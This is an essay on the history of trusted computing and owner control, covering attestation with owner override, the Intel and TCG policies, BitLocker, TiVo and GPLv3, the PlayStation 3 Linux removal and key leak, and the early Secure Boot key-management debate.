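Suppose a bank receives attestations from 10,000 customers' PCs. Viruses have altered 100 of them without the owners' knowledge, and the owners of another 1,000 have deliberately changed their software. Under plain attestation, the bank sees 1,100 machines that differ from the approved configurations and cannot tell from the hashes alone which 100 are infected. If it blocks them all, it protects the 100 virus victims but also shuts out the 1,000 customers who changed their software on purpose.

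If every machine has an override and all 1,000 owners who made changes use it to conceal them, the bank sees 100 anomalies, all of them infections. If only 600 of those owners conceal their changes, the bank sees 500 anomalies, of which 400 are owners' changes and 100 are infections.

The bank detects all 100 infections only if none of the infected PCs belong to owners who are hiding changes. The chip does not measure the values that an owner supplies, so an owner who hides a deliberate change also hides any virus on the same machine. If infections are equally common on changed and unchanged machines, 10 of the 100 infected PCs will belong to owners who are hiding changes, and the bank will detect the other 90. Those ten owners could still find the virus by asking the chip for a true report and checking it on another computer, but the bank would not know about it.

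Schoen (2003), replying in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, found a more serious problem himself. An attacker who has infected a customer's PC can also own a computer with a TPM. The malware sends the customer's connection to the attacker's computer, which opens its own connection to the bank. When the bank asks for an attestation, the customer's chip correctly reports the tampering. The attacker discards that report, uses the override on his own machine to sign the values of a clean PC, and sends the signed values to the bank. The bank then agrees on an encryption key with the attacker, who can read or change everything that follows. If all 100 viruses worked this way, the bank would see no anomalies.

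An override would let the attacker's chip leave the relay software running on his machine out of its report. The manufacturer's certificate would then prove only that some genuine TPM signed the report, but the bank needs to know that the customer's TPM signed it. Schoen's remedy was to tell the bank beforehand, through a separate channel, which chip belongs to which customer. A company's IT manager already has that information from setting up the machines, but a bank with millions of customers would need to do substantial work to collect it. Schoen considered this work justified if it meant that chips could never serve against their owners, though he admitted that it might make attestation less useful for some purposes.

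### What EFF conceded

EFF's 2003 analysis ends its case with a comparison of three kinds of PC. In substance it runs as follows.

| | No attestation | Attestation | Attestation with Owner Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can detect tampering that the owner doesn't know about | No | Yes | Yes |
| Organizations can enforce policies on their members | Less effectively | Yes | Yes, on computers the organization owns |
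| Network games can exclude cheats | No | Yes | No |
| Volunteers' PCs can do trustworthy, confidential computing for a project that distrusts the volunteers | No | Yes | No |
| Security policies can protect users from their own mistakes | With difficulty | Yes | With difficulty |
| Owners can gain whatever benefits robust DRM might bring them | No | Yes | No |
| Third parties can impose lock-in, forced upgrades or limits on backups | With difficulty | Yes | With difficulty |

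These losses occur because an override lets a PC's owner attest to a program other than the one running. In many network games, the program on a player's PC holds information that the rules hide from the player, such as an opponent's position. With plain attestation, the game's server can insist on an unmodified program, but with an override, a cheat can run a modified program and attest to the original. SETI@Home, which spread its calculations over volunteers' computers, would likewise have no protection against a volunteer who sent back false results. Schoen accepted that application developers would regret this. He thought it acceptable because an override takes away nothing that existing PCs could do, but the Unlimited Freedom blog disputed the use of existing PCs as the baseline.

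However, Schoen overstated his case when he wrote that the override would not undermine "any benefit claimed for the TCG architecture". In his comments to Intel that December, he quoted a passage from the alliance's January 2000 white paper that described a service provider checking a subscriber's machine before delivering content. An override defeats that use.

A company would keep control of its office PCs because the override belongs to the computer's owner. An employee can be physically present all day but lacks the owner's credentials, so the company's network still receives accurate reports. An employee who works on their own laptop, however, holds the credentials and could send the employer a false report.

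### Forgery, sealed files and physical access

Unlimited Freedom compared the override to "fixing" cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them. The blog argued that if EFF disliked attestation so much, it should ask for its removal. Schoen's relay attack shows that the comparison is fair when the recipient does not know which chip it is dealing with, because one dishonest owner can then impersonate a clean machine on anybody's behalf. The comparison does not hold when the recipient knows the chip and trusts its owner. Wagner examined several proposed business uses, including checks on public kiosks and on PCs whose users might install spyware, and found that an override would not interfere with them, because the party that wants the assurance owns the machines.

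Wagner was less convincing about consumers who want to know whether a company's server will protect their data. He asked why anyone would send sensitive data to administrators they distrust, but people ordinarily have to do this when they deal with a hospital or a cloud provider. An override would let the server's operator misreport what the server is running. Consumers would still be protected against an intruder who had altered the server without the operator's knowledge.

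The blog's objection about sealed storage is harder to answer. Schoen had proposed to leave sealing alone and blamed attestation for lock-in, yet a program can seal a user's documents to itself without any attestation, so that no rival program can open them. Schoen had already answered part of this objection. He argued that a film company needs attestation to make sure its file goes to an approved player, so an owner who can give a false attestation can receive the file in a program that does not restrict it. Overriding attestation does not help someone who has already written five years of letters in a program that seals everything it saves. Schoen's original 2002 proposal would have, because it let the owner open sealed data.

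Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, extended the objection to network services. A service could hide a shared secret in its own program, protect it with sealed storage and communicate only with programs that had it. Owners might find a way around the sealing, but he thought this would be hard for an average user. He called the override under-inclusive, because it leaves some lock-in possible, and over-inclusive, because it also blocks honest services that need protection against malicious users.

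Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded to the proposal in 2002 in *Schoen: Palladium Can Have an "Owner Override"*, a short post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He liked Schoen's argument but noted that people other than the owner often get physical access to a machine. A thief or a visitor who could press a button and read every sealed file would be a serious danger. The 2003 version is much less exposed to this because it requires the owner's credentials as well as presence, and it produces a false report without unlocking any data. Felten endorsed that version in CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003), judging that it would largely remove the loss of control while keeping most of the security benefits.

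A reader of that post asked why anyone needed an official override when hobbyists would soon sell add-on chips that faked attestations, just as they had sold add-on chips for game consoles. Schoen answered that people should not have to attack their own computers to correct their behavior, that hardware attacks cost far more than software attacks, and that later machines might resist hardware attacks better. He also feared that American copyright law, which restricts tools for bypassing technical protections, would deter people from supplying such chips. Bechtold thought that the same kind of law might forbid some uses of an official override.

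Manufacturers objected that a swindler on the telephone could talk an owner into pressing the key and typing the password, which credentials do not prevent. Schoen agreed, and did not think a technical solution existed. If a machine protects owners from their own decisions, whoever sets the protections can abuse that power, but a machine that always obeys its owner will also carry out a deceived owner's instructions.

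### Intel's policy

In September 2003, Intel published a draft *LaGrande Technology Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control* and asked for comments. The protections had to be off when a PC was sold unless the buyer had asked for them. Owners had to be able to refuse attestation, either altogether or for one transaction, and still use features such as sealed storage. Users had to be able to see everything that an attestation sent over the network. At about the same time, according to LinuxSecurity's *Intel Backs Off Security Plan*, Intel said it would aim LaGrande at businesses rather than consumers and dropped a plan to put the technology in all its processors.

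These were real concessions. Owners could refuse attestation without losing everything else, which went beyond an off switch. But Intel did not offer owners any say over what an attestation contained. Schoen objected that the policy treated control as the power to turn features on and off. He argued that nobody would say a buyer controls a computer merely because she can decide whether to switch it on.

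He also described a danger that most of the debate had missed. Spyware could use attestation to set up an encrypted channel to its developer that neither the owner nor any security software could read. It could collect personal data in sealed storage, send it out in small amounts, perhaps disguised as a check for updates, and stop working if the owner blocked the connection. Researchers in 2003 could take such programs apart to see what they did, but they might not be able to do so on a machine built to keep secrets from its owner.

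Intel committed to following the policy in its own products and promised to encourage other companies to do the same, but noted that it did not directly control their work. EFF said the policy had "no teeth." Schoen found it odd that Intel could not do more, because it also licensed a copy-protection technology called DTCP under a 49-page contract that bound manufacturers to detailed rules. He asked why Intel could compel its partners to restrict viewers but not to protect users' privacy.

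### The Trusted Computing Group's principles

In October 2004, EFF commented on a draft of the Trusted Computing Group's principles for the proper use of its technology. The draft condemned coercing people into using the TPM, but allowed it where it was "completely appropriate", for instance where a business considered it necessary for survival. Its example was a bank that might not stay solvent for long without insisting on attestation. Schoen pointed out that no bank insisted on attestation at the time and that banks were not failing as a result. He expected the exception to spread, since a company whose competitors force customers to attest can plausibly say that it must do the same.

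The draft also let an application refuse to work with other software only for "clearly-articulated security goals". Schoen argued that this excluded nothing, because any wish to stop somebody from doing something can be a security goal. He cited Apple, which had that year accused RealNetworks of using a hacker's tactics to make its music files play on the iPod. He wrote that if the group was serious about enforcing the owner's security policy, it should build chips that do so.

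Member companies had told EFF why they objected to an override. A firm that sends trade secrets to a partner under contract may want the partner's computers to enforce the terms, and an override would let the partner break them. Schoen accepted that this use was legitimate, though he thought the market for it was mostly speculative, and he suggested technical alternatives that might preserve it. An independent party could certify particular machines to particular recipients, so that a parent company could trust its subsidiary's PCs but a software publisher could not. Attestations could also be made slow to verify, using a mathematical puzzle that a recipient cannot solve faster by splitting it among many processors.

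If checking one report takes a minute, a firm with 50 partner machines needs under an hour, while a service with a million customers needs nearly two years of processor time. But the service can split the reports among a hundred processors and finish in a week. The puzzle would make it more expensive to demand attestation from the public, but a rich company might pay the extra cost.

EFF also listed the option of dropping attestation and keeping only sealed storage, which Unlimited Freedom had recommended a year earlier. An owner could start a PC from trusted media and seal a secret to that configuration. If the machine could later produce the secret, the owner would know that the software was unchanged, and a stranger would learn nothing.

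The group adopted none of these ideas in the principles it published in May 2005. The final text calls coercion an inappropriate use of the technology and requires that an owner's participation be opt-in. Writing again for Stanford CIS in June, Bechtold (2005) praised the group for admitting that some conflicts have no solution. But he noted that the text leaves "security" undefined and treats preventing coercive and anticompetitive behavior as outside the group's scope. Ross Anderson had argued that the group should have held the patents itself and licensed them on conditions, but Bechtold doubted that its members would ever have pooled them.

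In 2003, Bechtold described a legal rule as an alternative to the override, without deciding which was better. Under the rule, service providers would always receive true attestation reports but could act on them only for security reasons, so AOL could not use attestation to shut out Yahoo's messaging program. He recognized that companies would claim security reasons when they had other motives, and that the United States was unlikely to adopt such a rule soon. The principles of 2005 resemble his rule, but no regulator enforced them.

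Bruce Schneier, a security expert, still saw a use for the Trusted Computing Group's best-practice principles. In *Trusted Computing Best Practices* (Schneier on Security, 2005), he suggested that governments and large companies could refuse to buy products that did not comply with them. He also reported that Microsoft had delayed their publication and blocked the group from applying them to its software-only specifications. Schneier believed that Microsoft wanted to avoid having them apply to Vista, its next version of Windows. The group later extended the principles to all its specifications, for both hardware and software.

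## Locked appliances and the retreat of Palladium, 2004 to 2010

In late April 2005, a few weeks before the Trusted Computing Group published its principles, Microsoft confirmed that the next version of Windows would leave out most of NGSCB, the project once called Palladium. The omitted parts included remote attestation, which had caused most of the dispute. By then the makers of some television recorders were locking their products with a much simpler tool, a signature check at start-up. These recorders ran only software their vendors had signed, whereas Palladium would have let owners run any operating system.

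### Why Microsoft gave up most of NGSCB

The first report of the project's end came a year earlier. In May 2004 CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* quoted Mario Juarez, a Microsoft product manager, who said customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their applications. Almost immediately, Juarez told other reporters that the project was "alive and kicking", according to eWeek's *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking* (2004). Despite their opposing headlines, both articles describe Microsoft redesigning the system because of this complaint. In eWeek's account, the company hoped to let existing programs use the protections without modification.

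The complaint followed from the design, which protected a program only if its developer rewrote the sensitive part as an agent to run under the nexus. The agent worked only on a PC with a new processor, chipset and graphics card. Hardly anyone owned such a machine, so developers had little reason to write agents, and without programs that used the hardware, buyers had little reason to pay for it. Chipmakers had meanwhile added No Execute, which lets software mark areas of memory as data so that the processor will not run code placed there. It blocked a common kind of attack without a second operating system, and Juarez said that such advances had come faster than Microsoft expected.

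At its hardware conference in April 2005, Microsoft announced what remained of Palladium, a feature called Secure Startup that became BitLocker. Microsoft had dropped curtained memory and the protected paths to the keyboard and screen. Schoen (2005), who attended for EFF, reported that Windows would not support attestation either, so publishers would have no hardware-based way to force people to use particular programs. Only sealed storage survived, which protected the key to an encrypted disk. Greg Sullivan, a Windows product manager, told IT World Canada that this was "the first manifestation of the grand NGSCB plan" and that the rest might follow over time.

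A news story from that month, *Microsoft: 'Trusted Windows' still coming, trust us* (2005), attributed the retreat to the cost of the hardware and the burden of rewriting software. It also noted that some earlier fears about consumers and Microsoft's power over businesses had eased as the company revised the plan. The critics may have made Microsoft more cautious, but the company never gave them as the reason. Its spokeswoman Selena Wilson said in *Microsoft reveals hardware security plans* (Lemos, 2005) that NGSCB "was never designed" to lock users in. The evidence therefore favors a commercial explanation, but most of it comes from Microsoft's own staff, who had no wish to concede the argument.

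### BitLocker and its recovery key

Microsoft marketed BitLocker as a way to protect data on lost laptops. Peter Biddle, who had helped start Palladium, said that one large multinational was losing an average of a laptop a day in the taxis of a single American city (Ashford, 2005, *Longhorn gets real about security*). A Windows password did not help much, because a thief could read the files by starting the laptop with another operating system or moving the disk to another machine.

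Microsoft's *BitLocker Drive Encryption Technical Overview* describes how BitLocker encrypts everything on the Windows disk volume with one key and encrypts that key with a second, the volume master key. On a PC with a version 1.2 TPM, the chip seals the master key to the measurements of the early start-up components, so it withholds the key if someone has changed the boot code or put the disk in a different computer. Once the chip releases the key, Windows decrypts data as it reads it from the disk.

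Jim Allchin, the head of Windows, said inaccurately that the hardware would not let a thief boot other software. As Schoen explained, the other system would start, but the TPM would not unseal the disk for it. BitLocker thus relies on measured boot, and an owner can run Linux on the same machine without anyone's signature.

The owner can also bypass the chip. During setup an administrator creates a recovery key or a numerical recovery password, and either one unlocks the disk whatever the measurements show. A company can store copies for all its laptops in its central directory. An administrator can also suspend the protection to update the firmware. Ordinary users can't create the recovery credentials or suspend the protection. These options come close to the early version of Schoen's override that let an owner open sealed data. Microsoft could include them because BitLocker is designed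 to protect data from thieves and doesn't need to hide it from the owner.

Schoen welcomed the feature because authorized users could still copy all their data or move it elsewhere. But he warned that Microsoft was still developing DRM, which ordinary software could attack at the time, and that trusted hardware could strengthen it later. He asked users to watch which policies the TPM enforced and whose interests they served.

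### TiVo's signature check

TiVo sold a box that recorded television programs onto a hard disk. It ran on Linux, whose kernel is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), so TiVo had to give its customers the source code of its version of the kernel. Customers could change and compile that code, but the box checked the software's signature before starting it, and only TiVo could produce a valid signature. According to LinuxDevices' *GPLv3's device-related language evolves* (2007), a modified system would not start unless the owner took extreme measures, such as reprogramming or replacing a memory chip.

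LinuxDevices' *TiVo frets over GPLv3, Torvalds still unconvinced* (2007) lists quality control, the cost of customer support and legal liability among device makers' reasons for such locks. TiVo also depended on the goodwill of film and television companies, which did not want customers copying programs off the box. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), Stallman's organization and the publisher of the GPL, called such locking "tivoization".

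The FSF holds that the right to change the program in one's own television recorder means little if the recorder will not run the changed version. TiVo complied with the license, which covered only the code, and kept control through a key.

### Installation Information

The FSF tried to close this gap in version 3 of the license, GPLv3, released in June 2007 after public drafts. Early drafts treated the necessary keys as part of the source code and applied this rule to everyone who distributed compiled programs. Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, signs the kernel modules it compiles so that a customer's machine can reject tampered ones. Barr's *Torvalds versus GPLv3 DRM restrictions* quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, arguing that the draft would force Red Hat to publish its private keys, so the signatures would no longer protect anyone.

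The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) describes the replacement. A company that sells a covered device containing GPLv3 software must supply "Installation Information", meaning "any methods, procedures, authorization keys, or other information" the buyer needs to install and run a modified version on that device. The information must be enough to keep the modified software working, and the company may not impair the software merely because someone has modified it.

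A vendor can sometimes meet this requirement without handing over its signing key. The GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* explains that instructions, or a way to bypass the check, may be enough. A maker could therefore keep its key secret and let each owner enroll another. The broad wording also covers a device that uses no signatures and accepts only files with a particular hash, since its owner would need a way to change the hash.

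The FSF exempted devices on which nobody, including the maker, can install changed software, such as those with the code in permanent memory. It objected to makers keeping the power to modify a device while denying it to the buyer. The maker also does not have to provide a warranty or support for modified software, and a network operator may refuse a modified device if the change harms the network or breaks its rules for communication. The FSF left the last condition general on purpose. An owner could therefore have the right to modify a device but lose access to the online service that made it useful.

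### Why the clause covers only "User Products"

The Free Software Foundation limited the rule to "User Products", which are goods normally used for personal, family or household purposes, a definition borrowed from an American warranty law, and anything designed or sold for incorporation into a home. The rule depends on the type of product, not on who buys it. An accounting firm that buys fifty television recorders for its offices has the same rights as a family that buys one, but it has no rights under this clause if it buys a rack server or a telephone exchange made for businesses. The foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) adds that doubtful cases count as consumer products, and that a maker cannot avoid the rule by labeling a household product "for professionals".

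The FSF gave three reasons for stopping there. Companies and governments with specialized systems had told it that they sometimes "actually want their systems not to be under their own control", and it saw no clear need to interfere. Nearly all the locked devices that ran GPL software were consumer electronics. Consumers were also too weak and unorganized a market to make manufacturers drop the locks.

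An organization may want a system that its own staff cannot alter, but the first reason only supports letting buyers decline the keys. The exemption lets sellers withhold them from every business buyer, including those that want them. The second reason was a claim about the market in 2007, and the Software Freedom Conservancy, which helps to enforce the GPL, wrote in a later guide that the claim had remained true since the license came out. The third reason holds only if a business can bargain where a household cannot, which depends on whether the business has another supplier. eWeek called the narrowing a "sop to Tivo-style vendors".

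The rule left out most business equipment because the FSF judged in 2007 that the harm lay elsewhere. But the FSF also wrote that technical barriers to modification are wrong in any circumstances, and it promised in the license's preamble to extend the rule in later versions if the problem spread.

### Torvalds's objection

The narrower clause did not satisfy Torvalds. FOSSwire's *Linus and the GPLv3* (2007) quotes him as saying that the FSF had limited it to consumer devices after he pointed out problems with the original language, but had kept the part he opposed. He argued that programmers may set terms for the software they write, but have no "moral right to enforce our rules on hardware manufacturers". A TiVo customer had the source code and could run a modified version on other hardware. Anyone who disliked closed hardware could complain to the vendor or refuse to buy it.

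Torvalds (2007), in *Dual-Licensing Linux Kernel with GPL V2 and GPL V3*, also defended TiVo, saying it had obeyed the license and had even printed the license text in the main paper manual of its first model. He thought such a lock was the only reasonable choice for many companies faced with regulators and the record and film industries. Because he saw nothing wrong in what TiVo did, he thought a license that prohibited it could only be worse. He also wrote that the FSF's own lawyer had said the FSF could not sue TiVo in the United States.

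Much of this disagreement is about what the freedom to modify a program is for. Torvalds wanted improvements to flow back to other programmers, and TiVo's published source served that purpose. The FSF wanted device owners to be able to change what their devices do. Torvalds was right about signatures, and the FSF's redrafting largely addressed his point. His advice to buy something else is less persuasive for a household that wants a particular recorder, and it doesn't help someone who discovers the lock after buying.

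The Linux kernel stayed under version 2 of the GPL. TiVo had warned investors that wide adoption of GPLv3 might prevent it from using future improvements to Linux, but it could keep using new kernels and locking its boxes. The clause bound only makers who used programs released under GPLv3.

### The PlayStation 3 and "Install Other OS"

Unlike TiVo's box, which was locked from the start, Sony's PlayStation 3 originally let owners run Linux, an option Sony later removed. The console, which Sony launched in November 2006, ran only games and system software that Sony had signed, but its "Install Other OS" menu option let an owner set aside part of the hard disk for Linux and choose which system to start. Sony advertised on its website that the console could run Linux as well as play games and films.

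This freedom was partial because Linux ran on top of a hypervisor, a layer of Sony's software that controls which parts of the machine an operating system can reach. The hypervisor kept Linux from using most of the graphics chip's power but gave it access to the Cell processor, whose specialized cores were very fast at arithmetic for the price.

In August 2009 Sony announced a slimmer model without the "Install Other OS" option. A Sony engineer who worked on Linux support assured users on a mailing list that later firmware would not disable it on older consoles. In January 2010 George Hotz, a hacker known for unlocking the iPhone, announced that he had broken through the hypervisor. He had started from Linux and used a timed electrical pulse to disturb the console's memory. On 28 March Sony announced that firmware version 3.21, due on 1 April, would remove the option from the older consoles,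 citing security concerns.

Owners could decline the update, but those who did could no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network, play online, or play new games and Blu-ray films that required the later firmware. Owners of older consoles had paid for a machine that could both run Linux and play online, and from April they had to give up one or the other.

Refusing the update also became more limiting over time, because owners who refused could not play new games that needed newer firmware. Those who accepted could not return to an earlier version. Vendors have a good reason to block downgrades, since an attacker could otherwise restore software with a known flaw. On the PlayStation, the block also prevented owners from restoring a feature they had bought.

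Sony had a real security concern, because Hotz had used Linux to begin his attack. But the attack needed physical access and a soldered connection, so it threatened Sony's control over games much more than it threatened console owners. By the test EFF had proposed for attestation, the update served the vendor's interests against the owner's.

### The Air Force's Condor cluster

The US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, was one of the largest buyers of PlayStation consoles. It used Linux to link them into a supercomputer, the Condor cluster, for work such as processing radar and satellite images. The machine, which the laboratory presented in December 2010, combined more than 1,700 consoles with graphics processors and coordinating servers, and could perform about 500 trillion calculations per second. It cost around $2 million, which the laboratory estimated was five to ten percent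 of the price of an equivalent system built from ordinary computer parts.

The April update did not stop the laboratory's work, because the cluster did not need the PlayStation Network and could keep the old firmware. But the laboratory told the news site Ars Technica in May 2010 that broken consoles would be hard to replace, and that those Sony refurbished came back with firmware that no longer allowed Linux. The slim model, then the only one in production, had never allowed it.

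If five percent of 1,700 consoles failed each year and the laboratory couldn't find replacements, about 1,460 would remain after three years. A buyer who refuses every update can therefore still gradually lose the capability if the vendor controls repairs and new stock.

The price was low because console makers commonly sell hardware at little or no profit and earn their money on games. The laboratory bought no games, so Sony had no commercial reason to protect this use. Although the laboratory was a large customer, it had bought the consoles on ordinary consumer terms. GPLv3 would not have helped either. The console would count as a User Product whoever bought it, but the owners had installed Linux themselves, and Sony's own firmware was proprietary.

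### The leaked key and the lawsuit

Removing Linux did not keep the console secure for long. In December 2010 a group of hackers called fail0verflow showed at a conference in Berlin that Sony had made an elementary mistake in signing its software. In the signature method Sony used, ECDSA, the signer combines the file's hash z with the secret key d and a number k, which must be new and secret each time:

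s = (z + r·d) / k

Here r is a number computed from k, s and r together form the signature, and all the arithmetic is done modulo a fixed large number. Sony had used the same k repeatedly. Anyone with two signatures could subtract one equation from the other, which removes d, and then solve for both secrets:

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂), and d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r

With d, an outsider could sign software that the console would accept as Sony's. The group said it had wanted to bring Linux back, and argued that the console had gone unbroken for years because hackers who wanted Linux already had it. Hotz began his attack after Sony dropped the Linux option from the slim model, which fits that explanation, but one console's history can't prove it. Sony sued Hotz and members of the group in January 2011, and Hotz settled that spring by agreeing not to repeat the attack.

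Console owners sued Sony in California in April 2010, within weeks of the update. In December 2011 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, dismissed their case. He called their frustration understandable but found no legal theory that made Sony liable, given terms that allowed it to change the software and the network service. In 2014 an appeals court revived some of the consumer-protection claims, which concerned what Sony had told buyers about the console, but it did not establish a general right to keep a feature.

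In 2016 Sony agreed to pay $55 to owners who could show that they had used Linux and $9 to others, but the judge refused to approve the settlement. A second settlement, approved in 2018, created a $3.75 million fund to pay each claimant up to $65 and cover the lawyers' fees. The press reported that it covered up to ten million consoles, which works out at less than 40 cents each. No court decided whether Sony had been entitled to remove the feature, and the owners did not get it back.

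## The fight over Secure Boot keys, 2011 to 2013

Sony could take Linux off the PlayStation 3 because the console started only software that Sony had signed. The BIOS, the firmware in PCs of the time, instead ran whatever boot loader it found on the disk, which helped both people installing Linux and people writing malware. Its successor, the Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI), included an optional signature check called Secure Boot. In 2011 Microsoft decided to require Secure Boot on PCs that carried the Windows 8 logo, and for two years Linux developers and free-software groups argued with Microsoft about whose keys those PCs would accept.

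The malware threat was real. Edge (2012), in *LSS*, reported a talk by Matthew Garrett, a Red Hat developer who became the best-known critic of Microsoft's plan. Garrett explained that Microsoft had made Windows itself harder to attack, so attackers had moved to the boot loader, which runs earlier. A malicious boot loader can alter Windows while loading it and show a clean copy of the original to any program that inspects the disk.

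Secure Boot blocks software without reporting on it, whereas Palladium would have reported on an operating system without blocking it. In the comments on Brockmeier's *An update on UEFI secure boot* (2011), Garrett pointed out that an operating system cannot be sure it started with the check on, because a dishonest boot loader could give it a false answer. A bank therefore could not use Secure Boot alone to turn away Linux users. The danger was that owners would be unable to start Linux on their own PCs.

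### The four stores

The firmware keeps its Secure Boot keys in four stores in protected memory. The allowed list, called db, holds the public keys and hashes of software that may start. The forbidden list, dbx, holds those of software that may not. For a boot program x with hash h(x), signed with key k(x), the rule is:

start x if [h(x) ∈ db or k(x) ∈ db] and h(x) ∉ dbx and k(x) ∉ dbx

Here ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in". Because dbx overrides db, Microsoft can ban a program it signed if the program later turns out to have a dangerous flaw.

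The other two stores control who may make changes. The key exchange key (KEK) store holds the public keys of the parties who may edit db and dbx. The platform key (PK) is a single public key, and whoever has the matching private key may edit the KEK store.

| Store | Contents | Who could sign a change |
|---|---|---|
| PK | One public key | The PC maker |
| KEK | Public keys of parties who may edit the lists, including Microsoft | The PC maker |
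| db | Keys and hashes the firmware accepts, including Microsoft's key for Windows | Microsoft or another KEK holder |
| dbx | Keys and hashes the firmware refuses | Microsoft or another KEK holder |

To ban a faulty boot loader, Microsoft signs a new dbx entry with its secret key, and Windows passes the entry to the firmware. The firmware finds the matching public key in the KEK store, accepts the entry and refuses the boot loader from the next restart. If the laptop's owner writes a program to add her own key to db, the firmware rejects the change because she has no key in the KEK store. She needs a signature from Microsoft or the laptop's maker, or a way around the hierarchy.

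Keeping the PK separate from the KEK protects the PC maker, because the maker could sign a replacement if Microsoft lost control of its secret key. If the maker's own secret key leaks, as some makers' keys later did, Secure Boot no longer protects the machines that rely on that key.

A machine with no platform key is in setup mode, and software can fill its key stores without a signature. Installing a platform key ends setup mode and turns on signature checks. Bottomley and Corbet (2011) write in *Making UEFI Secure Boot Work With Open Platforms* that, under the UEFI specification, the platform key is meant for the "platform owner", meaning whoever owns the hardware. Microsoft's rules for Windows 8 machines assigned it to the PC maker instead.

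### The Windows 8 logo

The UEFI specification set no policy on who should use Secure Boot or with which keys. Microsoft could not force PC makers to use it either, and Windows 8 would still run on a machine with an old BIOS. But a maker that wanted the Windows 8 logo had to ship Secure Boot switched on, and the logo brought marketing money from Microsoft. Garrett said that laptop profit margins were "pennies", so the money mattered a great deal. Brockmeier concluded that the logo rule made Secure Boot more or less mandatory.

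On 20 September 2011, Garrett, writing as mjg59 (2011), gave the first widely read warning in *UEFI secure booting* that a PC with only the maker's and Microsoft's keys "will not boot a generic copy of Linux". He reasoned that PC makers could not each sign Windows with their own keys, because a boxed copy of Windows from a shop would then fail to start. Microsoft's key would so have to go into every machine, and no other operating-system company had the influence to get its key included in the same way.

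Signing Linux would not easily solve this. No central authority signed for all PCs, so a Linux company would have to persuade every PC maker to include its key. Developers and users who compiled their own kernels would need those signed too. GRUB 2, the usual Linux boot loader, was under GPLv3, and Garrett read that license's Installation Information clause as requiring the distributor to hand over the signing keys. He also said that add-on hardware would have the same problem, since a graphics card whose start-up code had no accepted signature would show nothing until the operating system took over.

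Microsoft replied two days later in *Protecting the pre-OS environment with UEFI*. Mangefeste wrote there that Secure Boot was a UEFI feature rather than a Windows one and that it did not lock out other operating systems. Microsoft required makers to turn it on by default and to prevent software from turning it off, so that malware couldn't. Makers could decide which keys to include and whether customers could add keys or disable the check. "At the end of the day, the customer is in control of their PC," he wrote, and as evidence he showed the settings screen of a Samsung tablet Microsoft had given to developers, which included an option to turn Secure Boot off.

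That conclusion didn't follow from the rest of his post. Customers would have as much control as the maker chose to give them, and Microsoft had given makers a strong reason to turn the check on and no reason to supply a way around it. In Garrett's experience, makers provided only the firmware functions their market demanded. Mark Doran, president of the UEFI Forum, was more optimistic. He told Brockmeier that, apart from kiosks, he could find nobody planning a machine without a switch to turn the check off, because too many customers still needed older versions of Windows. Garrett had heard that some machines would ship without the switch, though he too expected most PCs to have it.

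In *Management of UEFI secure booting* (mjg59, 2011), Garrett wrote that the real question was whether users could "manage their own keys", not whether they could turn Secure Boot off. With only an off switch, an owner has to choose between Linux and protection from boot malware, while key enrollment would give her both. William Arbaugh had similarly proposed in 2002 that owners load their own root certificates.

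### Garrett's six options

The UEFI specification let the firmware prompt the user to decide whether to start a program that had failed the check, and then store the program's hash. Browsers do something similar when they don't recognize a website's certificate. Because the hash would match only that exact file, the firmware would prompt the user again after every boot loader update. Users also tend to click through such warnings, so some would let malware run. Garrett had heard, correctly, that Microsoft's logo rules would forbid the prompt anyway.

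Another option was a single Linux key that every PC maker would include. Its holder would use it to approve the keys of individual distributions (packaged versions of Linux). PC makers would have to trust the holder, since any malware signed under that key would start on every PC, and Garrett knew of no organization they would trust that much.

Each distribution could instead ask every computer maker to include its key. Twenty distributions and 50 makers would need 1,000 separate agreements. Red Hat and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, could probably get many of them, but small distributions would not, and a customer might buy a laptop that could start Red Hat's system but not Ubuntu.

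A distribution could also ask Microsoft to sign its boot loader, since every PC would already trust Microsoft. Garrett thought it would look bad for Linux companies to depend on a competitor's approval, and in October 2011 Microsoft had not indicated that it would sign anything for them. Even if it did, this option, like the shared key and the separate keys, would work only for organizations that could obtain a trusted key, and would exclude volunteers, hobbyists and anyone who had modified a kernel.

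Those people could turn Secure Boot off, but they would lose a useful protection. The setting would also vary in name and location between machines, which Garrett called "a support nightmare".

Garrett preferred to let users enroll keys from removable media. UEFI already specified where on a USB stick or disc the firmware should look for a boot loader, and he proposed a standard location for a public key as well. If the user chose to boot from the stick and the firmware found a new key there, it would ask whether to install it. Later updates signed with the same key would boot without a prompt. The firmware would never ask about a key on the internal disk, so malware on a running PC could not trigger the prompt.

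This option also depended on the user's judgment. A reader objected that a boot virus on a USB stick could offer its own key and some people would press OK. Garrett had already addressed this in his post, arguing that an attacker who could persuade a user to boot from an unfamiliar stick could also persuade them to turn Secure Boot off. That is a reasonable answer where Secure Boot can be turned off. Other readers asked for the right to delete keys they distrusted, which his proposal did not cover. An owner who can only add keys still has to trust everyone whose keys the maker chose.

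### Restricted boot and the Linux Foundation's plan

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) started a petition that October. The FSF accepted the name Secure Boot for the feature as long as users could authorize the programs they wanted to run, including ones they had modified themselves. If makers used the check to stop users from starting anything except Windows, the FSF proposed to call it "Restricted Boot". The code and the hashes are identical in both cases, so the distinction depends entirely on who may edit the lists. An off switch did not meet the FSF's standard, because a user who turns the check off has not authorized anything.

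The Linux Foundation published a more technical plan the same month. Bottomley and Corbet proposed that every PC ship in setup mode, with no platform key. The first operating system to start would install its own key exchange key and then a platform key. A free operating system would generate a new platform key and save the secret half to a USB stick for the owner. Windows could instead install the PC maker's key, which would give up the owner's control. Bottomley and Corbet thought this was a legitimate choice for an informed user. The owner could always return the machine to setup mode and start again.

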